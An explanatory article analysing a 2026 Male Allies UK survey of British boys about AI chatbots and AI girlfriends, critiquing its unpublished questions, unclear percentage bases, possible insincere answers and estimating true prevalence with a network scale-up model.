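# The Male Allies UK survey of boys and AI partners (2026)

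## Male Allies UK, its two studies of boys, and what an AI partner is

In January 2026 the survey firm Research Without Barriers questioned 1,018 boys aged 12 to 16 across the UK about AI chatbots, on behalf of the company Male Allies UK. Of these boys, 20% said they knew someone with an AI "girlfriend" or "boyfriend". The report says in one place that 85% had talked to a chatbot, and in another that 85% had either done so or knew someone who had.

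Both figures come from Male Allies UK's *Boys and Bots* (2026), a short report of initial findings. The earliest known coverage is Royle's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Teen boys are choosing AI girlfriends over real ones*. The headline is about boys who have AI partners, but the 20% figure is the share of boys who know of somebody who has one. That group is probably much larger, since many boys can know of the same person.

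### A company that works with employers

Lee Chambers, a business psychologist from the Preston area in Lancashire, founded Male Allies UK and runs it with Jade Anderson, a sociologist and copywriter. They work on "allyship", by which they mostly mean men taking practical steps to support women, such as objecting to a sexist joke. Male Allies UK's *About us* sets out a vision of gender equality in every British industry, with men as active participants. Managers from BBC Studios, PwC and Channel 4 sit on the advisory board.

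Male Allies UK sells its services to employers. Its main sales page, *Engaging men in allyship and inclusion*, offers workshops, training programmes, consultancy and keynote speeches by Chambers. Workshop topics range from positive masculinity to the menopause, and the page includes praise from a diversity manager at the retailer John Lewis. The company formally launched this business on 11 October 2024 with an event at Zoom's offices in London, according to Lancashire Business View's *Male Allies UK launches at Zoom's London Headquarters* (2024).

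Male Allies UK is a private limited company, incorporated on 17 August 2023, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for MALE ALLIES UK LTD*. The back page of *The Voice of the Boys* (2025), the first of its two studies, lists a company number and no charity number. Journalists have sometimes mistaken the organisation for a charity, as in IBTimes UK's *Teen Boys Ditch Real Girlfriends for AI Chatbots*. Claridge (2025), in *Teenage boys 'increasingly turning to AI friends and girlfriends'*, more accurately described it as an organisation that focuses on the gender gap in the workplace.

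There is some excuse for the mistake. A pre-launch press release, ABNewswire's *Male Allies UK prepares for full launch of their corporate services* (2024), called the company a social enterprise and said that profits from its work with institutions would pay for work with boys in schools. In Britain, "social enterprise" describes a business's purpose, not its legal form. The law does provide a special form for such businesses, the community interest company, and a separate organisation with a confusingly similar name is registered as one. Companies House's *MALE ALLIES CHALLENGING SEXISM CIC* records that organisation as based in Hebden Bridge and incorporated in March 2022.

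The company's interest in the results matters more than its legal form. Besides its work on gender equality, Male Allies UK offers to help working parents understand trends that affect boys, so a striking finding about boys and AI also advertises its services. The sales page shows the 20% and 85% figures a little above the list of services, and Male Allies UK's *Research and resources* offers the studies and a free parents' guide next to a link to the paid work. Many companies publish surveys that also promote their services, and this doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check the wording. The company's report says in a headline that "85% of boys have had a conversation with AI chatbots", but the company doesn't always use the stronger version. Its sales page makes the weaker and safer claim that 85% have spoken to a chatbot or know someone who has.

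### Chatbots, companions and partners

An *AI chatbot* is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, whether its makers built it for general help or companionship. An everyday example is ChatGPT explaining a homework problem.

An *AI companion* is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, confidant or partner. One example is "Psychologist", a character on the service Character.AI. Users sent it 78 million messages within a year of its creation, according to *Voice of the Boys*.

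An *AI partner* is an AI companion that the user treats as a girlfriend or boyfriend. For the *Telegraph* article *The terrifying rise of schoolboys making AI girlfriends*, Mowbray (2026) interviewed a 15-year-old from Kent, identified as John. He had designed an AI girlfriend, a brunette called Alex, "as a laugh". He came to look forward to messaging her, and paid for pictures until his mother noticed the charges on her phone bill.

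John made Alex on Candy AI, a *companion app* (a service built mainly to supply AI companions). Mowbray found that a boy can choose a character's age, hair, figure, voice and temperament on such an app in under five minutes. English-language companion apps have a worldwide audience of more than 16 million people a day and 68 million a month, according to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a British report on young people's use of companions.

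Every AI partner is an AI companion and every AI companion is a chatbot, but most conversations with chatbots don't involve a companion. In a hypothetical year group of 100 boys, 80 might have used a chatbot, mostly for homework. Ten of those 80 might also talk to one for company, and two of the ten might regard theirs as a girlfriend. It would then be true both that "80% of boys talk to AI" and that "2% of boys have an AI partner". A reader who saw the 80% figure in an article about AI girlfriends, and took it as the share of boys who have one, would overestimate that share by a factor of forty.

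Using AI for homework is not much like using it as a companion. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a research organisation, says companions are designed for "attachment rather than efficiency" (AIBM (2025)). A boy can close a homework tool once he has his answer, but a companion app makes money if he stays, and Chambers told Mowbray that the apps encourage users to buy their partners virtual roses and jewellery. A parent might reasonably worry only about companions, or worry about both for different reasons, such as copied homework and the effect of a companion on a boy's idea of what a girlfriend is.

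A product's name does not always show whether someone uses it as a companion or a tool. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who was not looking for a companion when she began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in what she regards as a love affair with a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot. A survey limited to users of companion apps would miss her. Counting every Claude user would include many people who have only ever thought of it as a tool, so a survey has to ask people what they use the chatbot for.

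*Boys and Bots* is unclear about whether it means only companion chatbots or all chatbots. One passage refers to a conversation with "any form of AI chatbot (e.g. friend, girlfriend, therapist, character)". All four examples are companions, but "any form" would also include chatbots used for homework help. If the questionnaire used that phrase, boys could have read it either way.

### The first study: *Voice of the Boys*

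Male Allies UK came to AI indirectly. Chambers writes in *Voice of the Boys* that after eight years of interviewing people about their working lives, he kept hearing the same worry about what was happening to boys. He decided to go into schools and ask the boys themselves.

He did the fieldwork himself, over seven months of the 2024/25 school year. The sample was 1,032 boys, 890 at state schools and 142 at private ones. About 86% were in England and the rest were in Scotland and Wales. The Independent gave the number of schools as 37, a figure that is not in the report. The boys' ages are given as 12 to 16 in the report's method section, 11 to 16 in its introduction, and 11 to 15 in the company's press release, which survives as ABNewswire's *Male Allies UK releases Voice of the Boys research in UK Parliament* (2025).

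Each boy filled in a paper survey of 21 multiple-choice questions, with room for comments and a guidance sheet explaining some of the terms. Group discussions, or "listening sessions", came afterwards so that they could not steer the boys' answers. This was a sensible precaution, as was the guidance sheet's promise of anonymity.

The sampling is weaker, because the method section does not explain how Chambers picked the schools or how the schools picked the boys. The percentages describe these 1,032 boys and may not hold for boys in general. The report lists several other limits. It has no data from Northern Ireland or from boys outside mainstream schooling, it recorded no personal details such as ethnicity, and its fieldwork took place during heavy press attention to boys, some of it prompted by *Adolescence*, a Netflix drama about a teenage boy and online misogyny.

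Most of the 21 questions were about school, masculinity, feminism, friendship and places to go. Only the last was about AI. It asked, "Would you be open to having an AI friend?" Yes was the answer from 13.3% of the boys, while 31.5% said maybe and 55.2% said no. If every boy answered, about 137 said yes and about 570 said no.

The question about AI friends was about willingness, and it had no separate option for boys who already had one. The guidance sheet explains familiar words such as "trust" and "politicians" but not "AI friend", so a boy could have answered "maybe" because he was tempted or because he was unsure what the question meant. The report is also inconsistent about the "maybe" group. It first says that only 13% are open to an AI friend, but in the next paragraph it describes the "maybe" group, almost a third of the sample, as "open to the idea".

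The survey did not measure how many boys had an AI companion, let alone an AI partner. Yet the chapter on this is headed "Boys use AI for friendship, therapy, and romantic relationships". The support for that comes from what boys told Chambers. One said he had "AI friends and girlfriends" who were always there when he was bored. Another said he did not use them, but could tell when certain classmates had been up all night talking to theirs. These remarks are good evidence that some boys use AI this way, but they don't show how many do. According to the report, talk of AI companions also rose by 300% between the start and the end of the school year. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting number, because a rise from two mentions to eight would also be 300%.

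Boys seem to have raised the subject more than their parents did. The report also groups the worries of 185 parents and carers of boys under 20 headings, from misogyny and social media down to the loss of public services, but none of the headings is about AI.

### From the first study to the second

Lancashire Business View's *Male Allies UK launches new Voice of the Boys research in Parliament* says that the first study prompted the company to commission research into "the impact" of AI companions and girlfriends on boys, for release in early 2026. Male Allies UK's own page, *Boys and Bots*, also says that the earlier work "sparked" the new survey. The second study thus started from the view that AI girlfriends were already affecting boys, which was based on the listening sessions rather than the paper survey.

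The new study had a quite different design. An outside firm ran it, the boys answered 11 questions online over four days, and Northern Ireland was included. It was a chance to quantify what the boys had described, but the figure Male Allies UK published is based on what boys know about other people, as was the remark about classmates awake all night.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 school year | Chambers surveys 1,032 boys in schools |
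| October 2025 | Male Allies UK publishes *Voice of the Boys* |
| November 2025 | The company launches the report at the House of Commons |
| 20–23 January 2026 | Research Without Barriers questions 1,018 boys online |
| 17 April 2026 | *Fortune* runs the earliest known article on the new survey |
| 25 May 2026 | The *Telegraph* runs its article on schoolboys and AI girlfriends |
| June 2026 | Date of the *Boys and Bots* report file on the company's website |

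Events between April and June are unclear. Mowbray, writing in late May, said that the report had come out the month before, which fits the *Fortune* article. But no press release from April has surfaced, and how the figures reached journalists is unknown. An older version of the company's research page (Male Allies UK's *Research and resources*) lists the first study and the parents' guide but not the new survey. In late May, Markoff, a contributor to an online forum, looked for the source of the press stories, found only *Voice of the Boys*, and guessed that the company had not made the new report public.

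None of this is strong evidence, and a file's date can reflect a later revision. Still, it all suggests that for some weeks, readers of the press coverage probably could not look up how the survey's results were worded and could easily find a full report only on the earlier study.

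## What the 2026 survey asked, whom it reached and how precise its figures are

Male Allies UK briefly describes its 2026 survey method on the last page of *Boys and Bots*. Over four days in January, Research Without Barriers asked 1,018 boys 11 questions online. The boys came from Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and eight regions of England. The page also lists 20 cities, from Aberdeen to Plymouth, without explaining the list. The survey may have included only boys in those cities, which would leave out villages and small towns, or each boy may have picked the city nearest to him.

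A survey of this size and speed is an ordinary commercial product. YouGov's *Children and Parents Omnibus*, for example, offers answers from up to 1,000 children within three to five working days, and lists prices for surveys of up to 10 questions. There is nothing wrong with buying one, but readers can judge the published results only if the buyer also publishes some details of how the survey was done.

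### What Male Allies UK has not published

The company has released neither the questionnaire nor the tables of results. That leaves several things unknown:

- the wording of the questions and the answers on offer
- how many boys of each age, region and social background took part, and whether the firm set quotas (target numbers for each group)
- whether it weighted the answers, that is, counted some boys for more than others so that the sample matched the population
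- how it found the boys, and how it got permission to question them
- which boys answered each question
- where the boys' quotations come from

*Boys and Bots* includes nine quotations from boys, without their ages or locations. In the first study, such remarks came from the listening sessions. Boys may have typed the new ones into a comment box, or Chambers may have heard them in a school. One boy insists that "you" would have used chatbots too at 13, which sounds more like something said to an adult than an answer on a form. If the quotations didn't come from the survey, they can't illustrate the percentages printed beside them.

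Other British surveys of children publish much more detail about their methods. UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026) breaks down its sample of 2,018 young people by age and gender. The communications regulator, Ofcom (2025), describes its quotas and weighting in a separate technical report, along with a guide to how precise the results are. Ofcom's *Children's Online Knowledge and Understanding (COKU) Survey 2024* is the full questionnaire, including the instructions for screening out ineligible households. Ofcom is a public body with a research budget, so a small company can't be expected to match all of this, but it could post 11 questions on a website at no cost.

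*Boys and Bots* states that the research follows the Market Research Society's *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023). The society is the trade body for British researchers, and its code binds members and accredited companies. Their reports must contain enough information for readers to assess whether the results are valid. Their press releases should either give the wording of any question they quote or explain where to find it. *Boys and Bots* does neither, and it doesn't state whether Research Without Barriers is a member. Members must also meet reasonable requests for such information from anyone, so a reader who wrote to the firm might well get the questionnaire.

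### How survey firms reach boys under 16

Research Without Barriers has not described how it found the boys, but most firms go through parents. The polling company OnePoll questions children on their parents' accounts, according to its *Youth Research*. It asks each parent to think of the child whose birthday comes next, because asking for the oldest or youngest would skew the sample. Ofcom's contractor also contacts parents who have signed up to an online survey panel. The parent agrees, answers questions on subjects such as household income, and hands over to the child, who must also agree.

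Less commonly, recruiters approach the teenager first. When the agency YouthSight opened its panel to 13- to 15-year-olds, it advertised to them on social media and asked for their parents' email addresses. It then emailed the parents and followed up by phone (Research Live, 2020).

The Market Research Society's code requires a responsible adult's permission before anyone under 16 takes part, and the research firm must verify that permission and record who gave it. Its guidance, *Conducting data collection activities with children* (2024), says that a firm verifying permission by email must also use a phone call, text or letter, though it may use passwords to check parents who already belong to its panel. For questions about sexual or illegal activities, the adult must get a full explanation first.

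If Research Without Barriers followed these rules, parents knew that their sons would be asked about fake sexual images, and some presumably refused to let them take part. Parutis lists parental permission and household routines among the factors that affect whether children take part in household surveys. A boy who answers on his mother's account may also wonder whether she will see what he writes, and an online form cannot prevent a parent from answering for him.

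Boys aged 16 need no permission under the code, so the firm could have recruited them separately. If it did, any difference between them and the younger boys might be partly due to how the firm recruited each group.

Another of the society's rules affects the most quoted result. Members may not collect information about other people from a child, except to get an adult's permission. Read literally, the rule would forbid asking a boy whether he knows someone with an AI girlfriend. The society's guidance applies it to intrusive background questions, so a question that identifies nobody is probably acceptable. But the rule would have made it hard to ask who the friend was or how old, which researchers would need to know to avoid counting the same friend many times.

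### The results

The table gives every main figure in *Boys and Bots*. The *base* of a percentage is the group of respondents from which it was calculated. Male Allies UK does not state the bases, so the table shows the most likely ones.

The *margin of error* is how far a survey percentage would usually fall from the true one through chance in sampling alone. If 20% of all British boys aged 12 to 16 knew someone with an AI partner, about 95 out of 100 random samples of 1,018 boys would give a result within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%. The calculation is 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,018) ≈ 0.025, where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95%.

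| Finding | Result | Likely base | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have talked to a chatbot (or have done so or know someone who has) | 85% | All 1,018 boys | 2.2 |
| Know someone with an AI girlfriend or boyfriend | 20% | All boys | 2.5 |
| At times prefer speaking to AI over friends and family | 36% | All boys, or users only | 2.9 or more |
| Use chatbots because talking feels easy and questions cause no embarrassment | 43% | All boys, or users only | 3.0 or more |
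| Value the instant replies | 41% | All boys, or users only | 3.0 or more |
| Find the attention and connection better than in real life | 26% | All boys, or users only | 2.7 or more |
| Reason for AI relationships: no expectations or pressure | 54% | All boys, or about 204 who know someone | 3.1 or 6.8 |
| Reason: deciding when to engage | 50% | As above | 3.1 or 6.9 |
| Reason: easier than dating | 49% | As above | 3.1 or 6.9 |
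| Have seen images from a nudification app | 14% | All boys | 2.1 |
| Have seen the images shared | 67% | Perhaps the 143 or so who have seen any | 7.7 |
| Have made sexual images of friends with AI | "Almost 1 in 10" | All boys | 1.8 |
| Have made them of family members | 5% | All boys | 1.3 |
| Such content is made at home alone | 48% | All boys, or about 92 who made images | 3.1 or 10.2 |
| It is made at school | 47% | As above | 3.1 or 10.2 |
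| Believe AI use is growing as other avenues close | "Nearly half" | All boys | About 3 |

A nudification app uses AI to make a fake nude or sexual image of a real person. The calculations here treat "almost 1 in 10" as 9%, or about 92 boys.

These margins are minimums, because weighting widens them. Ofcom's panel survey of children's online behaviour included 3,406 interviews, but Ofcom gives its effective sample size after weighting as 2,645. A proportional loss here would reduce the 1,018 boys to an effective sample of about 790 and raise the margin on the 20% from 2.5 points to 2.8. The 20% is still quite precise if sampling error is the only error considered.

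### Two versions of the 85%

*Boys and Bots* words the 85% figure in two ways on a single page. A headline and the opening sentence make the stronger claim, which is about boys' own use, while a paragraph lower down makes the weaker one, which also counts boys who know a user. Male Allies UK's web page about the survey has both versions too. The stronger claim is the caption to a picture of ten smartphones, eight and a half of them coloured in, and the weaker one is in the list of key statistics beneath. The company's page listing its research has only the weaker claim.

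The weaker wording, "have used, or know someone who has used", is very probably correct. It appears in all three places, and a headline writer could easily have shortened it to "have used". It is hard to see why anyone would add the second half if boys had only answered for themselves.

On the weaker wording, the survey gives little information about how many boys use chatbots. If half of the boys had used one and 70% of the rest knew a user, the combined figure would be 50% plus 35%, or 85%. If a quarter had used one and 80% of the rest knew a user, it would be 25% plus 60%, also 85%. Boys' own use could therefore be as low as 25% or close to 85%. Research Without Barriers may have the answer in its tables, if the questionnaire offered "I have" and "someone I know has" as separate choices.

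The 85% figure is also oddly low if it covers every kind of chatbot, because it would mean that about 150 of these boys had never used ChatGPT or anything like it by January 2026 and knew nobody who had. Many boys may have taken the question to be about AI companions only, as the report's examples would have encouraged them to do. In that case the figure is high, and includes a good deal of hearsay about classmates.

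The same uncertainty affects other results. Male Allies UK writes that 43% of boys "use chatbots because" talking to them feels easy. Survey firms normally ask only users such a question. If half the sample had used a chatbot, 43% of those users would be about 219 boys, while 43% of the whole sample would be about 438.

### Percentages of unknown groups

The 67% figure is the clearest case of a percentage with no stated base. *Boys and Bots* reports that 14% of boys have seen images from nudification apps and that 67% have seen "the images shared". These can't both be shares of all boys, since any boy who has seen the images shared has seen the images. The 67% must describe a smaller group, most likely the 143 or so boys in the 14%. Two thirds of them would be about 96 boys, or 9% of the sample. The company's web page nevertheless reports that "67% of boys" have seen the images shared, which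 is about seven times too high if this reading is right.

The percentages for the reasons behind AI relationships are also less precise than they look. The report gives them straight after the 20% figure, with the phrase "when drilling down into why", so perhaps only the 204 or so boys who knew someone with an AI partner answered. If so, the margin of error on the 54% is about 7 points, and only ten boys separate the top reason from the bottom one. The three reasons could easily rank in a different order in another sample.

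Who answered matters more here than how precise the figures are. The reasons are best read as what boys think the attraction is. They came either from the 204 boys, who were explaining somebody else's relationship, or from all 1,018, most of whom were guessing about people they had never met. Either group may include boys who have an AI girlfriend themselves, but the published figures do not identify them.

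The figures on where boys make sexual images are even less precise. If the base is the 92 or so boys who admitted making one, 48% is about 44 boys and 47% is about 43. With a margin of error of 10 points, the true share for "at home alone" could be from 38% to 58%. A school could not use these figures to tell whether boys make the images mainly in bedrooms or in classrooms.

### Fourteen-year-olds, sixteen-year-olds and the North West

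Male Allies UK highlights results for two ages. The share of boys who have used a chatbot, or know someone who has, peaks at 90% among 14-year-olds. The share who sometimes prefer AI to friends and family is 43% among 16-year-olds, compared with 36% overall. Male Allies UK hasn't published the number of boys at each age. If they were evenly split, there would be about 204 at each age, and the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points on the 90% figure and about 7 on the 43% figure.

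A fairer test compares each age with the other four combined. If 14-year-olds are at 90% and the whole sample is at 85%, the other four ages must average about 84%. That gap of 6 points is slightly larger than chance alone would usually produce, which is at most 5. For 16-year-olds, the figures are 43% and about 34%, a gap of 9 points, where chance alone would usually produce at most 7.5.

Both would count as real differences if someone had chosen those ages in advance. If the company instead looked at five ages and reported the most striking, the probability that at least one would stand apart this far by chance is about 6% for the first result and 11% for the second. The rise at 16 is slightly more credible than that suggests, because the oldest group is a natural one to look at. But *Boys and Bots* has no figures for the ages in between, so readers can't tell whether the preference climbs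 steadily or jumps.

Calling 14 the "peak" is a stronger claim, because it requires the rate at 14 to be higher than at every other age. The other four ages average 84%, so the highest of them is at least 84% and the 14-year-olds' lead is at most 6 points. With two groups of 204, the gap would need to be about 6.5 points to be statistically significant. The survey therefore can't establish that chatbot use, even in this loose sense, is highest at 14.

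The report also gives the North West the highest uptake, at nine boys in ten. An even split across 11 regions would put about 93 boys in each. With samples this small, chance alone would typically put the top region at about 90%, even if boys everywhere were equally likely to say yes.

### Who joins an online panel

Margins of error assume a random sample. An online panel isn't random, since its members chose to join, usually for a small reward. Surveying boys involves further choices, because a parent joined the panel and then both the parent and the boy agreed to this survey.

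Quotas and weighting correct some of the resulting bias. Ofcom set quotas for its panel survey, but families in the top social grades (roughly, managers and professionals) still supplied 34% of the interviews while making up 28% of the population. Ofcom could give their answers less weight because it knew both figures. A firm can't do this for a trait it has no population figure for, such as how much time boys spend online. Households that fill in surveys for rewards may well spend more time online than most, and their sons may well be more familiar with chatbots. If so, the 85% and the 20% are both somewhat too high, though no one knows by how much.

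A survey's subject can also attract particular people. The ONS, the official statistics agency, has a Young Person's Safety Survey that covers sending and receiving sexual messages, and it gives a £10 voucher to each child who completes it. The ONS wants answers from everyone it invites, so it assures parents that children can take part without any experience of these topics. It is not known whether Research Without Barriers gave parents a similar assurance.

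### Insincere answers

Some people in online panels click through surveys to collect the reward, whether or not their answers are true. In February 2022 the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, asked members of such panels whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those who gave their age as under 30, 12% said yes, although the true figure rounds to zero.

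This matters most when a survey asks about something rare. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts how a December 2023 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov made international news by suggesting that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the question with the same wording on a panel recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses, only 3% of adults under 30 agreed. Pew notes, however, that opt-in polls can do about as well as more traditional ones for election polling.

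*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports the largest recent test. It asked 11,114 American adults four trap questions, each about something that virtually nobody could have done. Of these respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform, 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which the United States built only two, 9% said they had received money from a railway agency that closed in 1920, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% made at least one of these claims. The share was 9 percentage points higher among men than women, and people who gave their age as 18 to 29 were especially likely to make such a claim.

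A bigger sample does not guarantee reliable figures. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, reported that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12%. The polling firm YouGov had surveyed 19,101 adults for the first figure and 13,146 for the second, according to Lamb. With that many respondents, the margin of error on the 12% would be about 0.6 points. But the reported rise was unreliable because YouGov's 2024 data contained fraudulent responses. The society withdrew the report after YouGov found them, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. YouGov plans to repeat the survey with tighter controls, according to NatCen's *No revival in sight*.

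The Bible Society examined the data for three months before publishing. Its researchers asked about weighting, sampling error and much else, but as clients they could not access the systems YouGov used to detect ineligible respondents, as they explained in The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*. Male Allies UK was also a client and would have had to trust its research firm in the same way.

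All of this evidence is about adults, and boys may behave differently. A firm that verifies parents' permission should have fewer fraudulent respondents than one that lets anybody join. But if a survey is open only to households with a boy aged 12 to 16, an adult who wants the reward has a reason to invent a boy. Some real 13-year-olds also find it funny to claim falsely that they have made a nude picture of a relative.

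### What a few false answers would do to the rarest results

The sexual-image figures show some signs of this problem. According to *Boys and Bots*, these images spread quickly once made, so boys who have seen one should greatly outnumber boys who have made one. In the survey, about 143 boys had seen one and about 92 had made one of a friend, a ratio of only three to two. About 51 said they had made one of a family member. If all 51 are among the 92, more than half of the boys who made such images made them of relatives. If none are, about 143 boys had made one, the same number as had seen one.

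Both are possible, and the unpublished wording might explain the pattern. For instance, a boy could have counted a crude face swap as a "sexual image" but not as the product of a nudification app. However, the same pattern would also appear if a small group of boys said yes to everything.

Such a group can't be much larger than 5% of the sample, because anyone in it would have said yes to the question about family members. The next table shows each result recalculated without those boys, using 5% as the worst case.

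| Result | As published | If 5% of the sample said yes to everything |
|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot, or know someone who has | 85% | 84% |
| Know someone with an AI partner | 20% | 16% |
| Have seen nudification app images | 14% | 9% |
| Have made sexual images of friends | 9% | 4% |
| Have made them of family members | 5% | 0% |

Discounting the same 51 boys would barely change the figure for the most common answer, but would more than halve the "almost 1 in 10" and eliminate the 5%. Assuming that 5% of boys always answered yes is not extreme. In Mercer's survey, 7% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, which he treats as a sign of insincere answering. Boys who answered at random could also distort the results.

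There is also an error in the opposite direction, so the true share could be higher than 9%. A boy who has made a sexual image of a classmate has good reason to deny it, since he may be ashamed, his mother may be in the room, and he may be confessing to a crime. One boy quoted in the report says nobody wants to admit even to using chatbots. The survey gives no way to tell which error is larger. It is reasonable to believe that some boys make these images, but "almost 1 in 10" should not be treated as a measurement of how many.

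Research Without Barriers could quickly settle part of this by checking its data for whether the 51 boys also said yes to everything else, and whether any of them finished 11 questions in 20 seconds, although Mercer warns that speed checks miss most insincere respondents. Trap questions worked better in his test, cutting the share who said yes to 10 or more questions from 7% to 1%. A survey of boys could include a trap question about a chatbot that does not exist.

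### Why one survey cannot show a decline

*Boys and Bots* lists "evidence of declining peer interaction and emerging dependency" among its key takeaways. But the survey covers only one date, so Male Allies UK would need the same measurement from an earlier year to show that boys now spend less time with each other.

Male Allies UK's first study has no earlier figure for comparison, since its only question about AI was whether boys would be open to an AI friend. Ofcom, which has surveyed children for many years, compares results over time only where both the method and the question have stayed the same. It advises against direct comparison with its surveys from before 2020, because those interviews were face to face. When it changed its age groups in 2024, it reanalysed three years of old data to match.

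The published results also don't measure how much time boys spend together. The closest figure is the 36% who sometimes prefer speaking to AI over friends and family, but a boy might prefer a chatbot for an embarrassing question about his body and still see his friends as often as ever. The strongest support for a decline in that time is a quotation from one boy, who says his former best friend now talks to an AI companion after school instead of joining the others on the Xbox.

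Boys' impressions of a trend are not much better as evidence. Nearly half believe that AI use is growing as other avenues close, such as pornography sites, which now have an age limit of 18. Male Allies UK suggests cautiously that restrictions may be displacing the behaviour rather than reducing it. That may be so, but a 13-year-old has no way to know what other boys looked at before and after the age limit. Repeating the 11 questions in January 2027, with one added about time spent with friends, would give a first measure of some of these trends.

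## How many boys have an AI partner if one in five knows someone who does

If one boy has an AI girlfriend, ten or twenty other boys may know about it. The *prevalence*, meaning the share of boys who have an AI partner themselves, is therefore probably far below the 20% in the survey who know someone with one. The size of the gap depends mostly on how many boys know about each case, which the published results don't include.

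The share of people who know someone affected by something can be far larger than the share affected. *AP-NORC poll* (Neergaard, Fingerhut and Renault, 2021) reported that about one in five Americans had lost a relative or close friend to COVID-19 by early 2021. *The coronavirus pandemic* (AP-NORC, 2021) gives the exact figure as 19% of 1,434 adults. The disease had by then killed some 527,000 people in the United States, or about 0.16% of the population, so the share who had lost someone was roughly 120 times the share who had died. People were unlikely to mistake the 19% for a death rate because the death toll was in the news every day, but there is no official count of AI partners to correct the same mistake.

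### The simplest model

Let *p* be the prevalence, and let *k* be the number of peers whose habits a boy would know about. If one of those *k* peers had an AI partner, the boy would have heard. Suppose also that AI partners occur at random among boys. The chance that any one peer has no AI partner is 1 − p, and the chance that none of the *k* peers has one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *k* times. Everyone else knows at least one person with an AI partner:

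share who know at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) reports that the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and his colleagues used the same reasoning in 1989. If 20% of boys know someone with an AI partner, the equation becomes p = 1 − 0.8^(1/k). With ten peers (k = 10), 0.8^(1/10) is about 0.978, so the prevalence, p, is about 2.2%.

| Peers whose habits a boy would know about (k) | Prevalence (p) | Boys with an AI partner per 1,000 |
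|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 200 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 44 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 22 |
| 30 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2 |

In this model, the 20% equals the share of boys who have an AI partner only if each boy knows the habits of just one other person. Sampling error matters little by comparison. If each boy knows the habits of ten peers, raising or lowering the 20% by its margin of 2.5 points changes the estimate only to 2.5% or 1.9%.

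Nobody seems to have measured *k* for AI partners, but research on friendship gives some idea of its size. *A short‐term longitudinal study linking adolescents' metacognition, learning, and social friendship networks* cites a meta-analysis by Neal in which young adolescents who could pick as many friends as they liked from a list chose 5.5 on average. The numbers were much larger in *Evolution of social relationships between first-year students at middle school* (2021), for which Escribano, Doldán-Martelli and colleagues gave 151 Madrid pupils, mostly aged 12 and 13, a list of everyone taking part from their year. The pupils named 27 or 28 friends on average, and counted 11 to 14 of them as best friends.

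Putting these numbers into the formula gives a prevalence of about 4% for 5.5 friends, 2% for 11 and 0.8% for 28. The number of friends is only a rough guide to how many peers a boy knows about, because he may not know what a good friend does on his phone and may know a great deal about a classmate he dislikes. A range of 5 to 30 peers seems reasonable, which puts the prevalence between 0.7% and 4.4% before any corrections.

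Boys also differ in how many peers' habits they know, but this changes the estimate little. If half of all boys knew the habits of one peer and half knew those of 19, the average would still be ten, and the estimate would rise only from 2.2% to about 2.5%.

### A year group of 200

State secondary schools in England had an average of about 1,060 pupils in January 2026, according to the Department for Education's *Schools, pupils and their characteristics*. A school of that size with five to seven year groups has roughly 150 to 210 pupils in each. The average class had 22.6 pupils, so a boy in a mixed school shares a classroom with about ten other boys.

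Suppose two of the 100 boys in a year group have AI girlfriends, and each boy knows whether ten of the others have one. Each of those ten has a 98% chance of not having an AI girlfriend, so the chance that none of them has one is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The remaining 18% of boys know someone with an AI girlfriend.

Counting the boys directly gives almost the same answer. Ten boys know about each of the two cases, which makes 20, but one boy probably knows about both, so 19 different boys would answer yes. (The formula gives 18 because it treats a boy's ten peers as draws from an unlimited population, when the year group has only 100 boys.) Anyone who read this result as a prevalence would conclude that 19 boys have AI partners, when only two do.

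Other arrangements would produce much the same survey result. In a group of 100 boys, four with AI partners could each have told five friends, which would put the prevalence at 4%. Or 20 boys could all have heard about the same boy, which would put it at 1%.

### What would make the true figure higher

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. John, the boy from Kent, told Mowbray that he never mentioned his AI girlfriend to his friends because they would have mocked him. Ella, a 14-year-old girl, said that children often hide AI companions even from friends, because some think having one is cool and others think it's pathetic. A boy who keeps his AI partner secret, as John did, counts towards the prevalence but doesn't raise the share of boys who know someone with one.

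Secrecy could make the true prevalence much higher. Laga and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which people with HIV reported that only 49% of their relatives knew they had it. If boys with AI partners told only half of their ten closest friends, the survey's 20% would imply a prevalence of 4.4% instead of 2.2%. If they told one friend in ten, it would imply 20%. Some respondents may also have known about a friend and kept quiet. Laga and colleagues note that people were reluctant to admit in household interviews that they knew a sex worker, and a boy answering near his mother may be similarly reluctant to mention a friend's AI girlfriend.

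The model also assumes that AI partners are spread randomly among boys, which is unlikely because boys show apps to their friends. Escribano and colleagues found that by the end of the school year the Madrid pupils' social groups had divided mainly by gender and settled at around 15 members, so AI partners could easily be common in one group and unknown in another.

As an extreme example of such clustering, imagine that the 100 boys in the year group form ten closed circles of ten, and that everyone in a circle knows the others' habits. If one boy in each of two circles has an AI girlfriend, 18 other boys know about it. If all ten boys in both circles have one, 20 boys know someone who does. The survey result barely changes, although the prevalence has risen from 2% to 20%. No real school is like this, but the example shows that the 20% figure alone can't rule out a high prevalence.

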